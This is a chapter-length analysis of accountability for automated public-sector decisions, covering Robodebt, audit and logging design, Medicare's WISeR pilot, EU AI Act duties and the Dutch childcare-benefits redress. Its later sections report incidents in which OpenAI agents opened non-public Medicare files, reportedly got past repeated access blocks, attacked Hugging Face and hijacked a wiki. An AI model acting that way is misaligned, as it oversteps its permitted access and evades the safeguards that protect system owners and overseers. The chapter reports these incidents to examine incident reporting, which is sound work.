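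One loss at the tribunal should have been enough to start an investigation, because the legality of averaging didn't depend on the individual claimant. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department for legal submissions and invited it to the hearing, but it didn't attend, and its written submissions didn't consider whether averaging was lawful. The scheme continued until June 2020.

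The department complied with the rulings in individual cases but kept using averaging, arguing that not every tribunal member had rejected it. An agency may reasonably disagree with a first-tier decision, but it can appeal to get a more authoritative answer, and the department never did. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, so none of these cases brought the question to the second tier.

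Secrecy made this strategy possible. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions, but usually published second-tier ones. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also failed to mention Carney's decision in later cases, so other claimants had to make the argument from scratch.

The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary about the adverse decisions either. The manager of the appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and the branch didn't need to read them all to find the repeated error. If staff had recorded the reason for each loss,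 "averaging does not prove a debt" would have appeared hundreds of times.

The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and alert senior staff to them, and that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-tier decisions. According to Kyrou, the bill for the new tribunal went further, requiring its president to report systemic problems to ministers and allowing the president to send a case to a senior panel whose decisions other members would normally have to consider. Kyrou believes these provisions would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible but untested, and he acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle the case.

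A benefits office can close that gap with a rule of its own. Whenever it loses or settles a case that challenges a general method, it has a month to change the method, appeal, or publish its reasons for continuing to use it. The rule has to cover settlements because the office could otherwise pay off each claimant who found the error and keep making it.

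## Assigning responsibility: roles, records and audits

The department that ran Robodebt lost hundreds of tribunal cases over income averaging, but nobody told its most senior official about the losses. An organisation can avoid this by deciding, before it launches a system, who must be told about which problems and who can demand an explanation from those people. Naveed and colleagues argue that monitoring depends as much on clear responsibilities and escalation routes as on accurate detection.

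### A one-page responsibility table

The benefits office could fill in a table like this one, adding a named person and a deputy for each role:

| Role | Answers for | Facts to watch | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Using the model at all, its threshold, and reviewers' caseload | Share of suspensions that are wrong, waiting times, savings | The office's board |
| Data owner | Attaching the right records to each claim | Mismatched identifiers, late files, faults at each supplier | The board and the data protection regulator |
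| Reviewer | Her reasons for upholding or clearing a flag | The documents in the file and the claimant's replies | Her team manager |
| Appeal officer | Correct decisions on appeal, and remedies | Causes of reversals, payments not yet restored | The head of appeals and the outside tribunal |
| Developer | A model that performs as the contract specifies | Error rates of each version, known faults | The system owner, under the contract |
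| Person who can stop the system | Stopping it in time | Alarms, audit results, the agreed limit on wrongful suspensions | The chief executive |

The system owner probably has a savings target, so someone else needs the power to stop the system. The table also separates a reviewer's reasons from the number of claims she has to check in a day, since she controls only her reasons.

Someone may have to answer for an error they did not cause. If a payroll company sends a faulty file, the data owner still has to explain why the office acted on it. The last column follows Bovens's definition of accountability, since each person answers to someone who can question them and impose consequences.

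A duty with no name beside it is a warning sign. At the US Veterans Benefits Administration, nobody was responsible for reviewing overrides. The benefits office can look for such gaps by describing a made-up fault to each person in the table and asking who would deal with it. If the data owner and the developer name each other, the table needs more work.

### Reconstructing one decision

To explain a decision months later, the office needs a record of what it knew and did at the time. The obvious list has six items. For the claimant whose file contained a stranger's pay record, the log might look like this:

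| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data | Pay record received 20 April: £2,400 a month, Northgate Bakery, national insurance number ending 27B |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Output | 99% chance of being ineligible |
| Threshold | 20% |
| Reviewer's action | Upheld on 5 May: "earnings above limit" |
| Notice | Letter posted 7 May, with a copy of the text |

An investigator can use this to rerun version 4.2 with the pay record and get 99%, then without it and get 1%. The model's output was therefore reasonable given the bad data. She can also see that the office sent the letter a month before it stopped the payment.

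But the six entries don't reveal how a record ending in 27B came to be on a claim ending in 64C. For that, she needs to know which rule linked them and which fields it compared. She also needs to know what the reviewer's screen displayed. If it showed both numbers, the reviewer should explain why she didn't notice the difference. If it hid them, the system owner should explain the design. The office should therefore add at least four things to the list:

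- the rule that attached each record, and the fields that matched
- what the reviewer could see, and how long she had the file open
- every contact with the claimant, including failed attempts
- who approved the current threshold and linking rule, and when

The software also has to keep the old values. When the appeal officer removes the pay record, the software should add a new entry to the log and keep the old one. Otherwise a later investigator would see that the office suspended the claimant for earning too much, but would find no record of those earnings. For the same reason, the office has to keep version 4.2 of the model after replacing it.

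Courts need these records too. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites work by Calo and Citron on agencies whose automated decisions leave little or no record for a judge to review.

### How long to keep the logs

A detailed log also puts the people in it at risk. The benefits office would hold pay, health and savings data from 100,000 claims a year, plus data about other people whose records it attached to a claim by mistake. Storage costs are minor by comparison. At 2 megabytes a claim, a year of logs would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

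The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, but it does not set a fixed period. The office can comply and still have the records it needs for appeals and audits by keeping some logs longer than others. It keeps the full log of each of the 3,070 suspensions until all appeal deadlines have passed, or longer if a dispute is open. For claims it paid without suspending them, it deletes most of the detail after a few months but keeps the score, the model version and the threshold. It keeps the full logs of a random sample of paid claims for audits.

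Storing a reference to a fixed version of each document, instead of another copy, can reduce the risk further, and so can recording who opens a log. Fraud investigators shouldn't be able to search the logs for new suspects, because claimants would then have reason to fear the records that protect them.

Deleting logs too early should also have a consequence. If a claimant appeals on time and the office can't produce the log, the tribunal should assume that the missing evidence would have supported her. Otherwise, an office could win appeals by destroying its records.

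### Impact assessments and internal audits

An impact assessment is a written forecast, made before launch, of whom a system could harm and how badly, with a plan for what the organisation will do about it. The benefits office can make much of this forecast with figures it already has. If the board has set a limit of 10% on wrongful suspensions, a forecast of 48% should stop the launch. An assessment has no practical effect if it can't lead to a refusal, as when the form is completed after managers have fixed the launch date.

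An internal audit tests such forecasts against evidence. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose five stages for an audit during development. At the benefits office, they would work like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the model is for, which standards it must meet and whom it could harm. They record the 10% limit here, before anyone has seen a result.
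2. **Mapping.** They find out who builds, supplies and uses each part, and interview those people. This is where they would learn that one team links the pay records and another uses them.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents such as descriptions of the training data, test results and the contract. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, for instance with two claimants who share a name and date of birth.
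5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the standards from the first stage, agree on repairs with the people responsible, and advise whether to launch.

The order matters because it is tempting to choose a standard the system has already met. The audit ends with a repair plan, so someone can later check whether the office made the repairs.

### Who should do the audit, and whether it helps

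Auditors who know a system best are often the least free to criticise it:

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Low, because it has the same chief executive | Staff, files and the live system | Through management |
| Firm that the office hires | Limited, because the office chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | None beyond its report |
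| Public auditor, such as the UK's National Audit Office | High | Wide, often with legal powers, but usually after the harm | Usually publicity and pressure from parliament |

An office can strengthen an internal audit team by having it report to the board instead of the system owner. With a contracted firm, it helps if someone outside the office chooses the firm, the contract covers live data, and the office must publish the report whatever it contains. None of the three kinds of audit (internal, contracted or public) is both early and independent, so a system that can stop people's income needs an internal audit before launch and a public one later.

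Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether audits change practice is mostly individual cases, and they are not very reassuring. At the Veterans Benefits Administration, an internal warning about automated decisions on survivors' claims changed nothing, and public inspectors found the same problem years later. The agency has since promised improvements, but nobody has yet measured the results. HMRC changed its Child Benefit process before the National Audit Office published anything, so that audit mainly helped explain the failure.

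None of these cases shows what would have happened without the audit. A better test would measure the error rate with the same sampling method before and after the audit. If the benefits office found 192 wrong suspensions in a sample of 400 before an audit and 120 in a new sample of 400 a year later, the rate would have fallen from 48% to 30%, far more than chance would explain. Even then, the office would need to check whether something else, such as a new payroll supplier, had caused the fall.

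### Many contributors and silent suppliers

Suppose the claimant asks who took away her money. The payroll company sent a correct record about another person. An engineer linked it to her using a rule that a manager had approved five years earlier. The developer trained the model on linked records and assumed that the links were right. The reviewer had 24 minutes for a check that takes 45. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others, so there may be nobody to answer her if there is no responsibility table. Under such a table, the data owner has to explain the link, and the system owner has to explain why the reviewer had only 24 minutes.

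Suppliers can make the explanation impossible. Abiri distinguishes models that are hard to understand because they are complex from models whose details a company withholds as trade secrets. An office can't do much about complexity when it buys a system, but it can bargain over secrecy, and its position is strongest before it signs. The contract should require the supplier to:

- hand over every version of the model, or store it where the office and its auditors can run it
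- give notice of changes, and describe known faults
- provide logs in a form the office can read
- let auditors and tribunals test the system, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary
- help with appeals, with part of the fee depending on it

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a similar rule. When a federal department uses proprietary software, it must receive and keep the released versions, and the government must retain the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. If a supplier refuses such terms, the office can still use the supplier's model for tasks such as sorting post, but not for stopping anyone's income.

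### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones" describes one way responsibility can be lost. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

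A reviewer is in that position if the office can point to her signature on every suspension. Before blaming her, it should ask whether the error was visible on her screen, whether she had time to look, and whether she had the authority to clear the flag. It can check the first two in the log and the third in her job description. It can also compare her with colleagues who have the same caseload. If they miss 30% of planted errors, one missed error doesn't show that she was careless, but it's reasonable to ask her why if she misses 60%.

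Naming a human decision-maker can therefore weaken accountability as well as strengthen it. A Medicare programme has the same arrangement and adds a payment that depends on the outcome.

### WISeR: payment for refusals

Traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, has seldom required doctors to get approval before a treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of such approval, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain. One private company in each state reviews the requests, with help from AI. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal.

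The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, says in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews. WISeR's companies instead receive a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend, and they earn nothing for approvals. For each refusal that counts, CMS starts from the average regional cost of the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*.

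CMS has published several safeguards:

- The company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal.
- It gets one payment per patient for each service, however many times it refuses.
- It bears the cost of every resubmission, and doctors can resubmit without limit.
- CMS audits decisions, and can lower payments, withhold them or end the company's participation.

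Some simple arithmetic shows how far these go. Published accounts of the companies' share differ. The American Hospital Association gave it as 10–20% of the savings, according to HFMA, an association for health finance staff, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from an advocacy newsletter, puts it at up to 25%. Suppose that a service costs $1,000, the company's share is 15%, and a clinician's review costs the company $30. If r is the chance that a wrongful refusal is later reversed, the company's expected gain from it is:

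(1 − r) × 150 − 30

This is positive unless r is above 80%. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in 2024. Resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so r may be much higher in WISeR, but CMS has not published the figure.

The quality adjustment changes little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10% (EFF, 2026). A 10% cut would lower the break-even point from 80% to about 78%. The cut also applies to justified refusals, so a company with 10,000 of those would lose $150,000. It could recover that with about 1,430 wrongful refusals that nobody reversed. Losing the contract would be a much stronger deterrent, if companies believe that CMS would end it.

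CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The agency's request for applications requires companies to disclose their financial interests and bars them from selling services to doctors in exchange for approvals. These conflict-of-interest rules address outside interests, not the incentive in the contract itself.

The agency has a real problem, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards unnecessary treatment. Federal inspectors warned that spending on skin substitutes for wounds had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). CMS also cites an earlier approval scheme for five outpatient procedures, where half-yearly spending fell from $51 million to $35 million. But ordinary contractors ran that scheme,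 so the example supports requiring prior approval but not paying contractors based on refusals.

### What WISeR's first months show

Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after WISeR launched. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services outside the programme didn't change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the declines. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients lost wasteful treatment or treatment they needed.

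Refusals are hard to interpret for the same reason. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. High rates could come from the incentive, weak requests, or missing paperwork. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes the refusals to documents that didn't yet meet Medicare's criteria. Independent clinicians could settle the question by re-deciding a random sample of refusals, as federal inspectors did with Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019.

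The evidence about delays is better. Companies normally have three days to decide. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) uses letters that EFF obtained to describe how CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusal. It threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal was still not working after an extension.

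CMS held the companies to account, and some responded. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. Virtix claims to have cut its average response time from almost nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week. But Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. An average can be low even when some cases are very late, and companies' own figures need checking.

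Lateness is also easier to police than accuracy, because it can be measured by counting days. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on how the programme was working.

CMS is also responsible for the rushed start. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to EFF. CMS kept the date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval was the safer failure, since it cost Medicare money but didn't refuse anyone treatment.

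The bodies that oversee CMS have had limited effect so far. GAO decided in May 2026 that the notice setting up WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had called the notice guidance. GAO can't stop the programme, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Hanson reports that a House committee had backed a ban on funding for WISeR, but that the bill stalled. As of November 2026, WISeR is still running, and the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December.

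A benefits office would create the same incentive if it paid a contractor for each suspension. It could instead pay a fixed fee for each review and deduct a set share of the harm caused by each error, whether a wrongful suspension or a missed case. With the earlier costs of 900 and 1,500, a share of one tenth would mean deducting 90 for a wrongful suspension and 150 for a missed case. The office would have to find these errors by checking its own random samples instead of relying on appeals.

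### Legal duties and their consequences

The four articles of the EU's AI Act that deal most directly with governance and records are all in the part that lawmakers postponed in 2026. For high-risk uses such as benefits, they apply from 2 December 2027, with longer for some existing systems. The table gives their requirements as the EU adopted them in 2024, alongside the Canadian and US rules:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements | Consequence of a breach |
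|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | A system that automatically records events during its lifetime | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Provider | A quality management system, including who is responsible for what | Same maximum fine |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Competent oversight, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | Same maximum fine, but each country decides whether it can fine public bodies |
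| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, some private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use, with the results sent to the regulator | Not among the duties that carry this fine, so penalties depend on national law |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | A published impact assessment, with stricter duties at higher levels of impact | Measures within government, but no fines in the Directive itself |
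| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI | The agency must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver |

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a benefits office that accepts late appeals. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A provider could therefore comply without recording which rule attached a pay record to a claim, so the office should require that record in its contract.

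Canada's Directive sorts systems into four levels of impact, from brief and reversible to permanent. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. A suspension that could cost someone her home would probably fall into one of those two. Departments have had to follow the Directive since 2020, but a claimant harmed by a breach would normally have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

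The US memorandum replaced an earlier one from 2024 and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Having to stop using a system is potentially the most effective consequence in the table, because it ends the harm as well as punishing it. But each agency decides whether its own system is high-impact and whether to waive the rules. The definition of high-impact AI covers systems that serve as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. CMS could argue that WISeR's software falls outside this definition, because the software can only approve requests and a clinician signs each refusal.

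## After an error is found: stopping, tracing, correcting and reporting

Suppose that the benefits office takes six weeks to discover that a payroll company has been sending earnings in pence instead of pounds. By then it has stopped payments to dozens of eligible people, most of whom haven't appealed. The office now has to:

1. confirm the error by checking a few claims against original documents
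2. limit further harm
3. find everyone affected
4. correct their decisions without waiting for them to appeal
5. tell them what happened
6. compensate them
7. report the incident to the bodies that oversee the office
8. change the system and test the change

These steps overlap. If several suspicious flags come from one payroll company, the office should stop suspending that company's employees the same day. It can resume if the suspicion proves wrong.

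### Four ways to limit the harm

| Response | When it suits | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the system down | Nobody can tell which decisions are wrong | Ineligible claims go unchecked. If the software also approves payments, eligible people wait for money |
| Return to an earlier version | A recent update caused the fault | Old faults come back, and the old version may apply outdated rules |
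| Return to manual work | The office has enough trained staff | Long delays and hurried decisions |
| Use the system for fewer cases | The fault affects a group that the office can identify | Errors continue if the group is larger than the office thinks |

An earlier version of the model wouldn't help with the pence fault, because it would misread the same data. Manual work on every claim would require about 57 reviewers at 45 minutes a claim, compared with almost four for the flags alone. The other options can be compared using the earlier costs of 900 for a wrongful suspension, 1,500 for a missed case and 30 for a review. In one week:

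| Option | Missed cases | Wrongful suspensions | Total cost, with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the fault | 8 | 39 | 51,000 |
| Shut down and pay everyone | 38 | 0 | 58,000 |
| Pay the affected company's employees unchecked, and use the model for everyone else | 8 | 28 | 41,000 |

Narrower use does the least total harm. The office could reduce the harm further by having one reviewer check the affected company's claims by hand, since there are only about 38 a week. A shutdown does more harm than doing nothing, but only because the office rates a missed case as worse than a wrongful suspension. If the board has set a 10% limit on wrongful suspensions, the office has to stop suspending people regardless of the totals, because it was over that limit even before the fault.

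None of these responses undoes what the system has already done. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and then couldn't reverse the removal. Restoring an earlier version of the assistant wouldn't have given the customer her place back.

### Tracing a six-week fault

To find everyone affected, the office should start from the fault instead of from the people who complained, and work forward through its logs:

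| Log | What the office can learn from it | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming files | The company sent earnings in pence from 2 March to 12 April | Not yet known |
| Records attached to claims | Which claims the model scored with those files | 230 |
| Model version, inputs and scores | Which flags disappear when staff rerun the model with the right earnings | 215 |
| Reviewers' actions | Which of the 230 claims ended in a suspension | 72 |

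Rerunning the model isn't enough to show who was wrongly suspended. The model would have flagged the other 15 claims anyway, but a reviewer who saw earnings of £150,000 a month may have suspended some of those claimants because of that figure alone. Staff therefore have to decide all 72 claims again with the correct figures. About 68 of the claimants should be eligible.

If the office didn't keep that version of the model, it can't separate the 215 flags from the other 15. This does little damage here because staff can still check all 72 suspensions against the benefit rules. A bank that refused loans based only on its model's score would be worse off, because it would have no other rule to check the refusals against.

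Losing the inputs is more serious. If the payroll company later corrected its files and the office's software overwrote the old figures, the log would show ordinary earnings beside a 99% chance of being ineligible, with nothing to explain the score. If the log still showed the source of each record, staff could find the 230 claims by searching for the company. Otherwise they would have to recheck all roughly 420 suspensions from those six weeks, more than 80% of which are unrelated to the fault. If they also didn't know when the first bad file arrived, they would have to search further back.

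The office also has to trace the false earnings outside its own system, because it may have sent them to a housing department or put them in the training data for the next version of the model.

### Correcting decisions without an appeal

At the earlier rates of appeal and success, only about 12 of the 68 eligible people would get their money back by appealing. The office should instead restore all 72 payments at once and then review the claims, even though about four ineligible people will be paid for a little longer. HMRC likewise restored some Child Benefit payments without waiting for appeals.

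Automatic correction is much riskier when it takes money away. If the fault had led the office to pay people too much, some of them might have a good objection to repaying that isn't in the file. A member of staff should decide each overpayment case after giving the person notice and time to reply.

The letter to the 72 should explain the mistake, give the dates, and make clear that they don't need to fill in a form to get their payments back. It should also tell them how to claim for losses such as a late-rent charge. The other 158 people kept their payments, but some may have spent hours finding documents for a reviewer, and they deserve an explanation too.

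Back payments are easy to calculate, but other losses aren't. The office can pay everyone a fixed sum quickly, or assess each person's loss, which is more accurate but takes longer. The Netherlands has tried both on a very large scale.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and many lost their homes or jobs, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. A learned model contributed to this. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax office used the model from 2013 to choose applications for manual checks, and how one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model could therefore select people for a check because of their nationality, but it didn't determine how much they had to repay.

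That depended on the law and on how officials and judges applied it. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90% of it, and she could prove she had paid only €9,800. If repayment were proportional, she would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing reading that the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, she had to repay the full €9,000. Officials also investigated parents in groups and refused payment plans to people they wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence.

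Since the harsh recoveries began years before the model, a fairer model would have left much of the harm in place. Discrimination was still part of the scandal. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints from parents and found racial discrimination in 28, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report on the redress operation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These parents had chosen to complain, so this is not the rate for all parents.

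De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax office reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother, some of it rightly. It took money from her housing and healthcare benefits, and in 2017 it began seizing her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She eventually received €197,092 and said she spent it all on debts. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to her three children too, though it called the family's case exceptional.

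The ministry's figures for the end of 2025 give the scale of the main repair scheme:

| | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Recognised only at the second, fuller assessment | About 14,740 |
| Average award | €40,418 |
| Objections received, across all schemes | 19,903 |
| Total budget | €11.3 billion |

The scheme covers parents who suffered from the harsh rules as well as those the tax office accused of fraud. Each gets at least €30,000. The calculation includes 25% of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted.

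The fuller assessments took until the end of 2025, and their value was mixed. About 61% of recognised parents received no more than the €30,000 minimum, so a quick fixed payment would have given most of them about as much. But the quick first check had missed a third of the parents who turned out to be victims. Even the fuller assessments contained mistakes, or at least disputed judgements, since officials wholly or partly accepted 37% of the objections they formally decided.

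Many parents also lost more than the main award covers. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied for additional damages and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that works out each person's actual loss. At the committee's pace, clearing the queue would have taken 15 more years. The government asked these parents to choose one of two faster routes that use standard amounts.

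Parents can choose between an online service, which can make an offer within a month, and a foundation known as SGH, which listens to each parent's story and takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, as Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports, although the finance ministry had hoped more would use the faster service. SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. From October 2026 until that deadline, SGH would complete about 4,500 cases at its current pace, compared with about 10,000 at the required pace. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government is expected to miss the target. The budget is now approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris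 toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Courts have struggled to speed this up. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that decisions on actual losses had stalled completely and that fines for lateness were not helping. A lower court has kept imposing fines of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents otherwise have no way to enforce a judgment, as Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* explains. Both courts have a point, because fines can push an office that is able to decide but unwilling to, but they don't give an office the trained staff it lacks.

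Getting access to records is another obstacle. One father asked for his file in 2021 and never received it, despite several promises, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*. A parent without the file has to reconstruct events from as long ago as 2005 to prove a loss.

The main scheme required parents to apply by the end of 2023. A smaller scheme, for people who suffered similar treatment over other benefits, requires no application because officials find those people in the government's own records and pay them. By the end of 2025, about 4,800 people had received money because they had been wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence. Finding and paying people this way is closer to what the benefits office should do, although the payments began only in 2025.

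### The Australian Medicare portal

An organisation can also make repair harder by waiting to tell others about an incident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent made no decision about anyone, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But, as with many decision errors, the people who could limit the harm didn't know about it.

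OpenAI learned of the breach in August, when it reviewed its training incidents after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the breach. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew, and between 10 and 40 afterwards. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second period, so a deadline is worth much less without good monitoring.

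Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation for the email address, which was that staff had considered the matter technical and looked for technical contacts. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email.

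The first message can go out before all the facts are known, because it only has to give the time, the system and what remains unknown. With that information, the portal's staff could have saved their own logs and closed the gap while OpenAI kept investigating. Waiting for facts has some merit, because a false alarm wastes the other side's time and a wrong first account is hard to take back.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it report another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. The company says it has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra, in addition to OpenAI's own.

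OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the breach. In November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that AI companies will have to report such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review behind the announcement recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations match what went wrong.

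### Reporting under the EU's AI Act

The EU already has reporting rules in law. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
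- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report first, which answers Kwon's reason for waiting. A deployer such as the benefits office must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

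The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An organisation that returns to an earlier version should therefore save a complete copy of the faulty one first.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but they raise the same timing question as the right to an explanation in Article 86. Providers probably can't be penalised for failing to report until the high-risk rules apply, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

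Even then, many errors will fall outside the definition. The pence fault might not qualify unless a suspension seriously damaged someone's health or property, or breached a fundamental-rights duty. An incident like the Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify under Article 73 either, because the model was unreleased and wasn't part of a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

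### What voluntary databases can show

Anyone can learn from incidents that others have made public. According to entry 1707 in the AI Incident Database, the agent in the Medicare breach reportedly got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. A team that is about to give an agent web access could test whether it does either of these things. When the benefits office lists what might go wrong, it could search the database for incidents involving faulty payroll data.

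The database can't show how often such incidents happen. It doesn't count the systems in use or the decisions they make, so a rise in entries could come from more errors, wider use of AI or more journalists covering it. A single entry may concern one person or 43,753 people. The database also depends on disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but only after Reuters had reported it. No public database could have included the incident before that report. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI has since said the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

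### Reviews without blame, and personal liability

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Whoever is right, an organisation usually hears about an error from someone close to it, who may expect to be punished for speaking.

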